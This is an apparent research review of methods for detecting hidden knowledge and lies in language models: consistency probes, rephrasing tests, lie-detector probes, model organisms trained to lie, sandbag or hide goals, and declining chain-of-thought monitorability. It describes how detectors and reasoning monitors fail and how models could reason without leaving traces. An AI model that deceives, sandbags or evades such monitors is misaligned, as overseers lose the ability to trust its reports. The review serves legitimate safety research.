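A model can give the same answer to every rewording of a question because its developer trained it to repeat a lie, because it learned a common misconception, or because it is simulating a person who holds that opinion. Invariance therefore isn't enough to show knowledge. It isn't necessary for a model's answers either, since a model may know a fact but recall it only under some wordings. A probe meant to read a coherent credence should be invariant, but many readings unrelated to knowledge are invariant too.

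### Any feature can satisfy the loss

CCS trains a probe to give confident and opposite readings for the "yes" and "no" versions of a question. The first theorem in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) shows that for any yes-or-no feature of questions, some probe outputs that feature and has the lowest possible loss.

Let *h* be a feature that is either 0 or 1 for each question. It could be 1 for questions about cats and 0 for all others.

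1. Define a probe that gives the "yes" text the probability *p*⁺ = *h* and the "no" text the probability *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*.
2. The consistency term is [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]². Substituting gives [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = [*h* − *h*]² = 0.
3. The confidence term is the square of the smaller probability. One of *h* and 1 − *h* is always 0, so this term is 0 too.
4. The loss is a sum of squares and can't be negative, so the probe's loss of 0 is the lowest possible.
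5. The probe's answer is the average of *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻, which is (*h* + *h*)/2 = *h*.

The cat probe answers "yes" to both "Are cats mammals?" and "Are cats reptiles?", and its loss is perfect.

Real probes can approach probabilities of 0 and 1 but never reach them, so a second theorem covers the values in between. It uses a new probe that replaces each of the original's two probabilities with one minus that probability wherever the original's answer differs from the chosen feature. For example, 0.9 for "yes" and 0.2 for "no" become 0.1 and 0.8, which changes the answer from "yes" to "no". The consistency term stays at 0.01.

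The original confidence term does change, from 0.04 to 0.01, because it favours low probabilities. A probe forced to give every text the same probability would do best at 0.4, for no good reason. Farquhar and colleagues correct this by squaring the smallest of *p*⁺, *p*⁻, 1 − *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻. With that correction the whole loss stays the same, so for any probe and any feature, there is a probe with the same loss that reports that feature.

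The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. A linear probe is applied to one text at a time, so it could report the cat feature only if an activation combined "about cats" with the final "yes" or "no", like the combined features that Laurito and colleagues propose. Which probe CCS finds depends on which features stand out in the activations. Truth may be one of them, but we can't infer that from the loss.

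### Adding paraphrases to the proof

The paper does not extend this theorem to paraphrase sets, but the extension is short. Suppose that *h* depends on the proposition and not on its wording, as the cat feature does. The probe in the proof then gives the same reading for every wording in a paraphrase set, so the variance within the set is zero. An invariance term multiplies this variance by a weight *β*, so it adds nothing to the loss, however large *β* is. The total loss is still 0, and the term can't rule the feature out. It does penalise features that depend on wording, such as formality.

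With 100 propositions in ten wordings each, there are 2^1000 ways to sort the 1,000 questions into a "yes" group and a "no" group. Requiring all ten wordings of a proposition to fall in the same group reduces this to 2^100, or about 10^30. Only one of these sortings puts all the true propositions in the "yes" group and all the false ones in the "no" group. Few of them would correspond to anything in a model's activations, but one that does may still not be the correct one.

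Further logical constraints would rule out some of the remaining features. A rule that nothing is both a mammal and a reptile would eliminate the cat feature. But a sensible person's opinions obey such rules too, so the constraints tend to remove arbitrary features and leave the ones most easily mistaken for what the model knows.

### Random words, Alice and the professor

Farquhar and colleagues then tested what probes pick up in practice. They used DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla and two 11-billion-parameter versions of Google's T5, one of which was further trained to follow instructions. They compared CCS with the top principal component and with k-means, which sorts the differences between paired activations into two clusters. They ran each method from 50 random starting points and reported every run.

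They ran the experiment that Laurito and colleagues later repeated, in which film reviews ended with "banana" or "shed". On Chinchilla, all three methods classified the reviews correctly only about half the time, no better than guessing. The principal component and k-means detected the added word instead, as did many CCS runs, some perfectly. A probe trained with labels still worked, so the activations still contained the answer.

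In a more realistic experiment, Farquhar and colleagues described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. The probes' outputs mostly matched Alice's opinion, though with the instruction-trained T5 this took five statements of her opinion instead of one. Farquhar and colleagues concede that the probes may have detected only whether the word attributed to Alice matched the word at the end of the text, and not an opinion.

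In another experiment, the model had to infer Alice's opinion. The task was to choose the topic of a text, and the prompt showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla then gave her wrong answer on texts about companies but did well on other topics. The principal component and k-means remained accurate, as did all the methods on the instruction-trained T5.

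One innocent explanation for this result is that the probe may have been tracking the truth of the whole sentence instead of the topic. The texts ended with "Alice says", followed by a choice. If Alice always gives the wrong answer about companies, a text in which she does so accurately reports what she says, so a probe that tracks truth would pick it out.

The last experiment was the Professor Smith test, which Laurito and colleagues also repeated. On Chinchilla, asking for literal, careful answers raised accuracy, especially for the principal component and k-means. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detects knowledge shouldn't depend on such instructions. But the instructions may have changed what the model worked out as well as the probe.

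A paraphrase term could remove some of these distractors, but only if they vary within each paraphrase set.

| Distractor | When it is constant within a set | What a paraphrase term could do |
|---|---|---|
| "Banana" or "shed" | When all wordings of a review end with the same word | Remove it if researchers vary the word within each set |
| Alice's stated opinion | When all wordings report the same opinion | Remove it if researchers vary the opinion within each set |
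| Alice's rule about companies | Always, because rewording a text doesn't change its topic | Nothing, unless some prompts leave Alice out |
| Instructions about care | When all wordings use the same instructions | Reduce the differences between instructions, but leave any misconception that survives them all |

Rewording only the reviews would not remove any of the distractors, because they are in the text around the reviews. Researchers can vary a distractor on purpose only if they know it is there. Farquhar and colleagues tried several prompt templates at once and found little overall effect, but they didn't penalise a probe for giving different readings under different templates.

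### Whether the impostors are few enough to list

Collin Burns, who led the work on CCS, had suggested a way around this problem in 2022. He expected a model to represent only a few truth-like features consistently, such as its own view and what people would say. A model gains little from computing what one particular celebrity would think of every sentence it processes. If researchers could find all the truth-like features, they would need only a little more information to choose the right one.

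Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. Models can represent a great many features, and representing superstitions and the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps them predict text from the internet.

The two sides may be talking about different features. Burns's argument is about the features a model computes for an ordinary question, while the reply is mostly about those it could compute if prompted to. The experiments with Alice show that a prompt can make a distractor prominent, but neither side has counted how many distractors are active without such a prompt.

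Even if the list of candidates were short, we would still have to choose one. Three questions with known answers could in principle single out one candidate among eight, but only if the candidates disagree on those questions. A human simulator agrees with people on every question that people can answer, so such questions could not rule it out.

### Harder tests of the same methods

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of methods on Llama 3.1 models that had no chatbot training. Besides CCS and the principal component, they tried a prompting method in which the model labels examples and reuses its labels over several rounds. They also trained a probe on labeled examples of an easy task, judging which of two numbers is larger, and applied it to harder tasks.

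The tests cover three conditions that are common in real use but rare in benchmarks. One is the presence of a feature that stands out more than truth. In one test, the model was given a correct and an incorrect solution to a school maths problem and told that a professor agreed with one of them, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. For most methods, adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense changed accuracy by less than 2.

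A paraphrase term would target the wrong features here. Rewording a solution naturally changes its punctuation and may change its tense, so the term could remove those two features, which did the least harm. But rewording would leave the professor's opinion unchanged.

The same applies to the political claims from a fact-checking website. When the prompt asked whether a claim was factually correct, every method except combinations of many principal components gave answers that matched the claim's political leaning better than its accuracy. Rewording a claim usually doesn't change its political leaning.

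Another condition is an unbalanced training set. Someone looking for malicious code, for example, will have mostly harmless examples. The normalisation step in CCS can then erase the answer. Suppose an activation is 5 for texts ending in "yes" and −5 for those ending in "no", plus 0.2 if the text is true and minus 0.2 if it is false. If every claim in the training set is correct, the activation is 5.2 for every "yes" text and −5.2 for every "no" text, so subtracting each group's average leaves only zeros.

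On the maths problems, CCS and the principal component did get much worse when every training solution was correct. By the same reasoning, they should also have failed when every training solution was incorrect, but they did at least as well as on balanced data, which Canavan and colleagues call surprising.

On sequences of computer commands, when at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no method that used those examples had an AUROC above 0.75. The probe trained on number comparisons doesn't use those examples, so the imbalance couldn't affect it. It reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the 8-billion one.

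The third condition is a question without a definite answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political value judgments, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give extreme scores to the solutions and middling scores to the value judgments. They measured this by the share of the total variance in scores that came from variation among the maths solutions. The share is 50% if both groups have the same distribution of scores, and it approaches 100% if the political scores cluster tightly around the maths average. No unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 60%, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths. A probe can therefore assign a confident credence to a claim even when there is no fact for the model to know.

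Canavan and colleagues also tried two remedies. The first is an ensemble that combines the scores of many probes, in the hope that some track truth. It can weight each probe by how well it agrees with the others or by how well it does on the easy labelled task. Weighting by performance on the easy task is close to Burns's idea of listing candidates and choosing among them. The second remedy trains a single probe on both the CCS loss and the easy labels.

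Both helped in some tests, as the ensembles of principal components did on the political claims, but neither worked reliably across them. Agreement among probes is also doubtful evidence when most of them have picked up the same distractor. Because the easy task was so different from the hard ones, the results may understate how much labels from a more similar task could help.

These failures would be hard to notice in real use, because people turn to unsupervised methods when they don't have the correct answers they would need to check whether the method worked.

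### False beliefs that researchers implant

In the experiments so far, the model still held the right answer and the probe read something else. A model may also lose the right answer, or at least stop treating it as right. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Believe It or Not* by deliberately giving models false beliefs. They mainly did this by having a language model write tens of thousands of documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that assume a falsehood is true, and then training the target model on them.

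One falsehood was that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Others ranged from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For comparison, the researchers wrote persuasive instructions telling an unmodified model that a falsehood was true. They mostly used Llama 3.3 70B and ran three kinds of test.

- Generality: does the falsehood affect tasks that don't mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget?
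- Robustness: does the model keep to it when told that its training included something false, or when another model argues against it for four turns?
- Representation: does a truth probe, trained on general knowledge, read the falsehood as true and the real fact as false?

| Source of the falsehood | Indirect tasks | Under challenge | Truth probe | Plausible interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
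| Instructions in the prompt | Usually follows it | Often abandons it | Usually reads it as true | Playing along |
| Training, plausible falsehood | Usually follows it | Usually keeps it | Usually reads it as true | Mistaken |
| Training, absurd falsehood | Follows it less often | Often abandons it | Less often reads it as true | Mixed |

The instructed models show that truth probes can mislead. A falsehood can affect a model's answers on indirect tasks, and an ordinary truth probe can classify it as true, even though the model would still abandon it under pressure. The probe apparently detected what the model was treating as true in that conversation, so a detector that compared the model's statement with the probe's output would have found no conflict.

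A model that repeats a plausible falsehood implanted by training is better described as "mistaken" than as "lying". Under the definition Cooney and colleagues adopt, a liar believes its statement is false, and these tests showed little sign of such a belief. The models argued against their opponents and cited supporting details from the invented documents. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, letting the model reason for longer barely weakened its belief in the implanted falsehoods.

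The absurd falsehoods don't fit either description well. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The model may hold both the false law and the correct one, and which one it uses may depend on the task.

Slocum and colleagues also looked for a more sensitive probe. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model and added 20 facts that needed no implanting. They then trained probes to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested them on the one left out. The probes caught most of the falsehoods, but they missed all the invented events dated after the model's original training data ended and three of the five from before that date.

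Even when the probe detects a false implanted fact, that doesn't show that the model disbelieves it. The invented documents used more words for surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have responded to that. Implanting true facts as well controls for some such differences, but not necessarily all.

A newer method makes the belief depend on the prompt. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of falsehoods, with each document preceded by a tag that stated its falsehood. They then put a new falsehood in the tag. After training on 10,000 falsehoods, the model acted on the new one without citing the prompt 86% of the time on simple questions, compared with 9% for the original model.

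They also examined the model's middle layers with a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates activations into the words they point toward. In the original model, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared far more often when the statement in the tag was false than when it was true. The trained model did not show this large difference, and the readings resembled those for a falsehood implanted by ordinary training.

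Yet with a suitable training setting, the same model was no more likely than the original to assert the falsehood without the tag. The network presumably still stored the correct fact, so the lack of an internal sign that the statement is false doesn't show that the model has lost that fact. The training also somewhat reduced words for falsity when false statements appeared outside the tag, so part of the change may be a general loss of scepticism. When users pushed back, the model gave up these beliefs more easily than ones implanted one at a time.

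Whether such a model is mistaken or suppressing what it knows depends on whether we consider one conversation or several. During a conversation with the tag, it behaves much like a model with a false belief. Across conversations, it has information that it reliably fails to use when the tag is present. We can reveal this by removing the tag, but not by rewording the question, which leaves the tag in place.

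### Training a model to answer consistently

Developers have good reason to train models to answer consistently, since users want the same answer however they phrase a question. But a model can become consistent by giving either the right answer or the same wrong answer to every phrasing.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained models to ignore irrelevant additions to a prompt rather than rewordings of it. They paired a plain question with a version in which the user favours a wrong answer. One method trained the model to answer the second prompt as it had answered the first. Another trained it to have similar activations on the text the two prompts share.

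Both methods made models less likely to adopt the user's wrong answer, without lowering accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Matching answers was much better than the other method at stopping jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. On one set of harmful requests, it cut the jailbreaks' success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%, though the model also refused more harmless requests that looked harmful.

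This works if the answer to the plain prompt is good. The researchers warn that the training could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe, and for the jailbreak experiments they kept only cases where the model had refused the plain request. Facts are harder to filter this way because, without an answer key, a developer can't tell whether the copied answer is right.

In the Galileo museum example, the model under pressure gave 1846 in 13 of 20 replies to wording 3, but in only 3 of 20 to wording 1. Training it to respond to every wording as it did to wording 3 would raise the total number of replies giving 1846 from 20 to 52 out of 80. Training it to respond to every wording as it did to wording 1 would lower that total to 12, and wording 3, the only one that had exposed the pressure, would no longer do so. The model would look equally consistent in both cases.

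A model can also give consistent answers while its activations differ. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B to give matching answers to the two prompts, its activations for those prompts moved further apart. A probe might therefore still detect a difference that the answers no longer show. Training the model to match its activations directly could remove that difference too.

*Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides figures for actual paraphrases. The researchers trained a small model to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but lead another model to answer wrongly. They then trained Qwen3-8B on such paraphrases of questions from SimpleQuestions, a set of short factual questions. To test the result, they had several models write eight paraphrases of each question and kept those that another model judged equivalent. The table below gives the percentages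 of questions for paraphrases by DeepSeek-V3, with the last two rows calculated by subtraction.

| Answers across the paraphrases | SimpleQuestions, before | SimpleQuestions, after | PopQA, before | PopQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 5.7 | 18.3 | 6.1 | 10.6 |
| Sometimes right | 36.3 | 17.6 | 20.4 | 13.9 |
| Never right | 58.0 | 64.0 | 73.5 | 75.5 |

On SimpleQuestions, the share of questions with mixed results fell by 18.7 points. The share that the model always got right rose by 12.6 points, and the share it never got right rose by 6.1, about a third of the net change. The split was similar on PopQA, a second set of factual questions not used in training.

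This training also raised average accuracy over individual paraphrases, which is the case for using it. The gain was 2.9 to 5.2 points on SimpleQuestions and 1.4 to 2.7 on PopQA, depending on which model wrote the paraphrases. Yu and colleagues conclude that the model became more consistent on questions it could already answer. The questions it no longer gets right may not be a real loss, because some of the earlier right answers may have been lucky guesses, which become rarer once a model settles on one guess. Counting how many wordings of those questions the model answered correctly before training would help to separate lost guesses from lost knowledge.

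The argument against this training is that it made errors harder to spot. Among SimpleQuestions items with at least one wrong answer, the share that also had a right answer under another wording fell from 39% before training to 22% afterwards. A detector might still catch an error if the wrong answers differ from one another, which these figures don't measure. Yu and colleagues call the training experiment preliminary, and it didn't include a model with an incentive to lie.

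Sutradhar and Roger had the same problem with a different warning sign. Their model sometimes wrote phrases such as "the provided facts state", which showed that it was merely following the tag. They trained it further, rewarding it for acting on the falsehood without mentioning the tag, even in its written reasoning. The measured rate of belief rose on most tests, but they caution that the model may only have learned not to mention the tag. The lens readings were useful here because the reward hadn't depended on them.

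Setting some wordings aside for later tests may not preserve the warning sign. Yu and colleagues found that the gains from consistency training carried over to paraphrases written by models that hadn't helped write the training data. That is good for users, but the training could also make a model's answers consistent on the wordings that testers had kept back. A developer who wants to use rewording to look for hidden knowledge should therefore run those tests before the training and keep a copy of the earlier model.

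## Choosing among rephrasing, probes and other detectors

No study seems to have compared rephrasing tests and probes on the same verified lies, so it is unclear which catches more of them for a tolerable number of false alarms. The broadest comparison so far comes from Cooney and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute. It covers four detectors, none of which rewords the question.

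### Four detectors and 31 models

- The reasoning judge is another model, GPT-5.5 Pro. It reads the conversation, including any reasoning the tested model wrote before replying but not the instructions it was following. It rates its confidence that the model lied from 0 to 10, and 8 or more counts as a lie.
- The Apollo probe learns from activations on simple factual statements that follow an instruction either to be honest or to deceive. Its score for a reply is the average over the reply's words.
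- The Did-You-Lie probe reads the activations at the model's "yes" or "no" after the tester asks whether it lied in its last message. It can flag a lie even when the model says "no".
- The unrelated-questions classifier uses 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the reply. It looks at how strongly the model leans toward "yes" or "no" on each, so it needs the model's output probabilities but not its activations.

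Cooney and colleagues first tested these methods on models instructed to lie. They took trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then asked them again with one of 64 prompts that encouraged honesty or one of 64 that encouraged lying. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to stick to its story if challenged.

The 31 models had between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. All four detectors worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. The judge's results varied most, with a balanced accuracy of 0.98 for several of the strongest models but only 0.52 to 0.60 for Llama 3.3 70B and three Gemma models. Those four don't write out their reasoning before they answer, so the judge could assess only the reply.

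The researchers also reworded the follow-up question and retrained the Did-You-Lie probe each time. Median balanced accuracy was 0.82 for "Did you lie?" and 0.79 for questions about whether the reply was honest or truthful. Accuracy varied much more for individual models. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.87 with the "lie" wording, 0.73 with "honest" and 0.78 with "truthful", while one Qwen 3.6 model scored highest with "truthful". A tester who relies on a single wording may therefore misjudge a particular model.

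### Models trained to lie

To test lying that a model has learned in training, Cooney and colleagues built 13 model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to show some behaviour so that they can try detectors on it. The 13 came from seven designs and two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. (One of the 14 combinations didn't lie consistently enough to use.)

Two designs hold a fixed belief about the user's gender and deny having it. Another deliberately does badly on maths questions in English but not in other languages. The remaining four invent citations, promote themselves, flatter Anthropic researchers, or steer users away from requests that might harm animals. All seven discuss the secret in their written reasoning but deny it in their replies.

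The table compares median results for these organisms with results for the same base models under instructions to lie.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, instructed | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

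The reasoning judge still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82.

On the organisms, the Apollo probe still usually ranked lies above honest replies, but its balanced accuracy was near chance, partly because its cut-off was wrong for these conversations. The researchers had set the cut-off to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies. Moving it would recover some of the lost accuracy, but choosing a better one requires known lies from the same model, which real investigators seldom have.

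The detectors also failed for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary Qwen model the gender secret as an instruction, the Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions detector performed at chance, so neither can detect this style of lie however the model acquired it. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the instructed version, so training probably caused its drop on the organisms.

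### Why the reasoning judge had an advantage

Cooney and colleagues kept only conversations in which the model's reasoning clearly showed the secret belief, so every lie in the test came with written evidence that the judge could read. Suppose a model lies 100 times and mentions its secret in the reasoning 60 times, and the judge catches 50 of those 60 lies and none of the other 40. The judge has caught half of the lies, but its score rises to 83% (50 out of 60) after the filter removes the other 40.

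The researchers needed a filter like this because an organism might deny knowing the user's gender by reflex, with no belief behind the denial. An organism's reasoning isn't conclusive evidence of a belief either, since the training included examples of that reasoning. As a further check, they set tasks where the belief mattered but nobody asked about it. One was to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, where a woman would write "allée" and a man "allé". The Qwen 3.5 organisms followed the gender they had learned in 60% of cases, and the Qwen 3.6 organisms did so in 78%. On 94% of new maths questions, the maths organisms reasoned about underperforming.

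These checks support the claim that the organisms hold the beliefs, but checking a belief is also a form of lie detection. A test set of verified lies can therefore include only lies that some method has already detected, and the most important lies may be ones that no method detects. Making an organism's belief easy to detect in one way may also make it easier to detect in others, which would make every detector in the comparison look more accurate than it is.

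A model's training history can partly solve this problem. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) accept three grounds for saying that a model believes something: the conversation contains clear evidence for it, the model says it when the tester removes the pressure to deny it, or the model has gone through training that it could hardly have mastered without absorbing it. The last ground can apply even if the model never reveals the belief. But the tester must be confident that the training produced a belief rather than a habit of speech, and work on implanted falsehoods shows that training can produce something in between.

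Earlier test sets were often weaker on this point. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. Many were versions of Llama 3.3 70B, whose reports about itself are unreliable. Before any special training, it answered "yes" to 4 of 22 questions, falsely reporting hidden goals or similar behaviour. A detector may fail on such models because they aren't lying.

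### Lies of an unfamiliar type

Detectors can also fail because they were trained on one type of lie and then applied to another. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples in 12 settings for *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study by Anthropic and its research fellows. In one setting, a model learned that it would be deleted if it played chess above a certain level.

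They labelled lies by comparing neutral answers with answers under pressure, as *The MASK Benchmark* does. When GPT-5 reviewed the labels with full information, about a quarter of them changed. Part of the trouble was that mentioning the user's opinion sometimes changed an answer at random, toward the opinion or away from it, and the first labels had counted every change toward it as a lie. A baseline measuring how often harmless rewording changes an answer would have exposed this.

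Hopkins and colleagues trained Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied, rather than using probes. Training raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie it included. On new types, AUROC stayed at about 0.70 to 0.75, little better than asking a model without this training. Detectors trained on other lies were nearly useless on sandbagging, although training on one false claim of inability helped with another.

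Asking a larger model worked much better. Qwen3-235B reached 0.98 to 0.99 with no special training, and models generally did better when asked about another AI's conversation than about their own. These results deserve some caution because, in some settings, the instructions openly told the model to lie, so a detector could use those instructions without measuring what the model knows. GPT-5 also helped decide the labels, so part of the score may reflect agreement between two language models on what counts as a lie.

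Some models may have no access to the real reasons for their answers. In one of the 12 settings, examples in the prompt taught the model to choose whichever option had a star beside it, and the model then justified its choice without mentioning the star. If the computation that wrote the explanation had no access to the star's effect on the choice, a follow-up question couldn't reveal it.

Probes on activations show the same weakness with new lies. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, varied how much of a model a detector could use. Detectors that used only the text of replies, which four models gave when instructed to lie or be honest, had AUROCs from 0.78 to 0.91. Adding activations from the layer nearest the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each layer further from the output added 0.01 or less. Detectors with access to every sampled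 layer averaged 0.99 on the type of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on new types. Training on more examples of the same type tended to make results on new types slightly worse.

The probe for Llama scored 0.49 on one of the new types, in which models choose wrong answers to potentially dangerous multiple-choice questions. Cooney and colleagues' automated reviewer disagreed with 34% of that dataset's labels on Llama's supposed lies. Bad labels pull any detector's score toward 0.5, so the probe may be somewhat better than its score there. Bad labels can't explain the whole pattern, because scores fell on the other types too.

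Hollinsworth and colleagues give the best reason to think that better probes can overcome much of this. They trained probes on 163,016 conversations from 28 sources, and their most flexible probe combined activations from six layers and many words instead of one layer. In one test, two organisms gave the same denial of a hidden goal, but only one was lying, so nobody could tell from the text which one it was. The probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

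They also report that their probes are highly effective in the setting where Cooney and colleagues' probes did badly, so the earlier probes evidently missed information that was there. When Cooney and colleagues trained the single-layer Apollo probe on more varied data, its median accuracy on instructed lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. The gain therefore probably depends on the larger probe as well as on the data.

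A probe for lies will probably still miss a model that believes what it says. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) describes this problem and reports that its probes caught the lying model 96% to 100% of the time. When a model plays a persona, it is harder to tell whether it is lying or believes what it says. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists, and collected 8,916 replies. Many of the eight earlier probes they tried failed, especially at separating true from false replies by the same character.

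### How long visible reasoning will stay useful

The reasoning judge depends on models writing down what they are doing, and that is becoming less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026), also from the AI Security Institute, finds that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

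According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing any working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Denying a known fact takes far less thought than such a problem, so the model could presumably do it without leaving a trace in its reasoning. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this only under explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often models do it unprompted.

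The trend may well continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that base models that predict text better can do more reasoning without writing it down. It also finds that a model can gain more control over what it writes through reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, or through training on text from other models. OpenAI calls unwritten reasoning and control over writing imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor. For now, an admission in the reasoning is strong evidence of suppression, though finding no admission is only weak evidence against it.

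### Knowledge that no wording may bring out

A tester who relies on replies can find only what a model can say. *Inside-Out*, by Gekhman and colleagues, gives a rough idea of how much that leaves out. The researchers asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on people's spouses, book authors, record labels and manufacturers. They collected 1,000 replies to each question, added the true answer if it had never appeared, and used a probe to rank all the candidates.

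For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the true answer in 1,000 tries, but the probe ranked it above every wrong answer. The share falls to 7.2% if the model must also have given the true answer a probability below 1%. One question asked who makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW", which has an engine called the B58, a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first and "Volvo" second.

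Luck could account for some of the 9%. A random ranking would put the true answer above *n* wrong ones in about one of every *n* + 1 questions, so the result is impressive only if most questions drew many more than ten different wrong answers, which they probably did after 1,000 tries on questions this hard to guess.

The figure also doesn't show that rewording can't reveal the knowledge, because the researchers used only one wording of each question. An answer with a one-in-a-thousand chance per try has about a 37% chance of never appearing in 1,000 tries. If another wording raised the chance per try to 1%, the answer would appear at least once in 300 tries 95% of the time. The share that no wording would reveal is unknown and could be well below 9% for these models. It probably also differs between models, since the average gap between internal and outward knowledge was 57% for Gemma but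 14% for Llama.

Someone without the weights can recover part of this knowledge by offering the model candidate answers. The best outward measure that Gekhman and colleagues tried was the probability that the model called a given answer true, but it isn't as good as the probe. In the Volvo case, that probability was 0.98 for both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group".

Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, uses a model's activations to identify which of several candidate answers it recognises. Some police forces use a similar test, which shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger response to it. Across eight models, Dingeto's method picked out the recognised answer with a balanced accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87. On questions the models couldn't answer, it scored 0.28 to 0.40, compared with 0.25 for guessing. The score stayed high when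 a model hid an answer but fell to the level of an unknown question after training had removed the knowledge, so the method can distinguish suppression from ignorance, which rewording can't do. However, a model that has learned a misconception would presumably recognise it too.

### The methods side by side

| Method | Access needed | What it measures | Main false alarm | Main miss | Best evidence |
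|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing test | Replies | Whether answers change with the wording | Ignorance or unstable recall | A falsehood the model repeats under every wording | Lin and colleagues: C³ caught 67% of sandbagging and flagged 5% of honest cases |
| Belief-then-pressure test | Replies and control of the prompt | Whether a motive changes a stable answer | A prompt that changes the model's belief | Pressure that the tester can't remove | *The MASK Benchmark*: labels matched hand-assigned ones 86% of the time |
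| Supervised probe | Activations and labelled examples | Similarity to known lies or falsehoods | A cue that accompanied lies in training | New types of lie, and sincere false beliefs | Hollinsworth and colleagues: 94% of lies caught, 3% false alarms |
| Unsupervised probe | Activations and contrast pairs | A feature that is consistent under negation or rewording | A prominent opinion or topic | Truth, when another feature stands out more | Mallen and colleagues: CCS recovered 66% of the AUROC gap |
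| Follow-up question | Replies, or activations if a probe reads the answer | Whether the model treats its earlier reply as false | Confession to something the model didn't do | A model that stands by its lie | Hopkins and colleagues: AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 for one large model |
| Reading the reasoning | The model's written reasoning | Written signs that it knows another answer | A lie that the model considers and rejects | A lie that needs no written reasoning | Cooney and colleagues: balanced accuracy of 0.82, on lies chosen for readable reasoning |

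Readers can't use the last column to rank the methods, because each figure comes from different lies. A fair comparison could start with Cooney and colleagues' organisms. Researchers would ask every question about the secret, and every control question, in ten checked wordings, then compare the rephrasing test with the probes at the same false-alarm rate. The rephrasing test might well do badly, since the organisms learned to deny their secrets in answer to many different questions. It could do better on the censored models that Casademunt and colleagues studied, which sometimes answered truthfully.

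### A procedure for a user with replies only

1. Ask the question in about ten checked paraphrases, and ask the original wording ten times for comparison.
2. Ask each wording again with the suspected pressure removed. Include a version that mentions the favoured answer but gives no motive to choose it.
3. List the answers that appeared, add any other plausible ones, and ask the model to judge each as if someone else had written it. Use several wordings here too.
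4. Read the model's reasoning if the provider shows it.
5. Run the same steps on questions whose answers are known and that are subject to the same pressure, to find out how often each signal misleads.

| Answers across wordings | When the pressure is removed | What the user may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Stay the same | The answer is stable. It may be knowledge, a misconception or a lie whose cause is still present. |
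| Agree | Change to a different stable answer | Suppression is likely, provided the pressure gave the model no new evidence. |
| Conflict | Still conflict | Ignorance or unstable recall is likely. There is no evidence of hiding. |
| Conflict | Settle on one answer | The pressure was probably suppressing that answer under some wordings. |

The signals from steps 3 and 4 can strengthen or weaken these conclusions. If the answers always agree but the model rejects its own answer when someone else appears to have written it, the user has a reason to look further, but not proof of a lie. If every signal agrees, the user can say that these tests found no suppression, but not that there is none, because a model that has thoroughly learned one false account could pass all of them.

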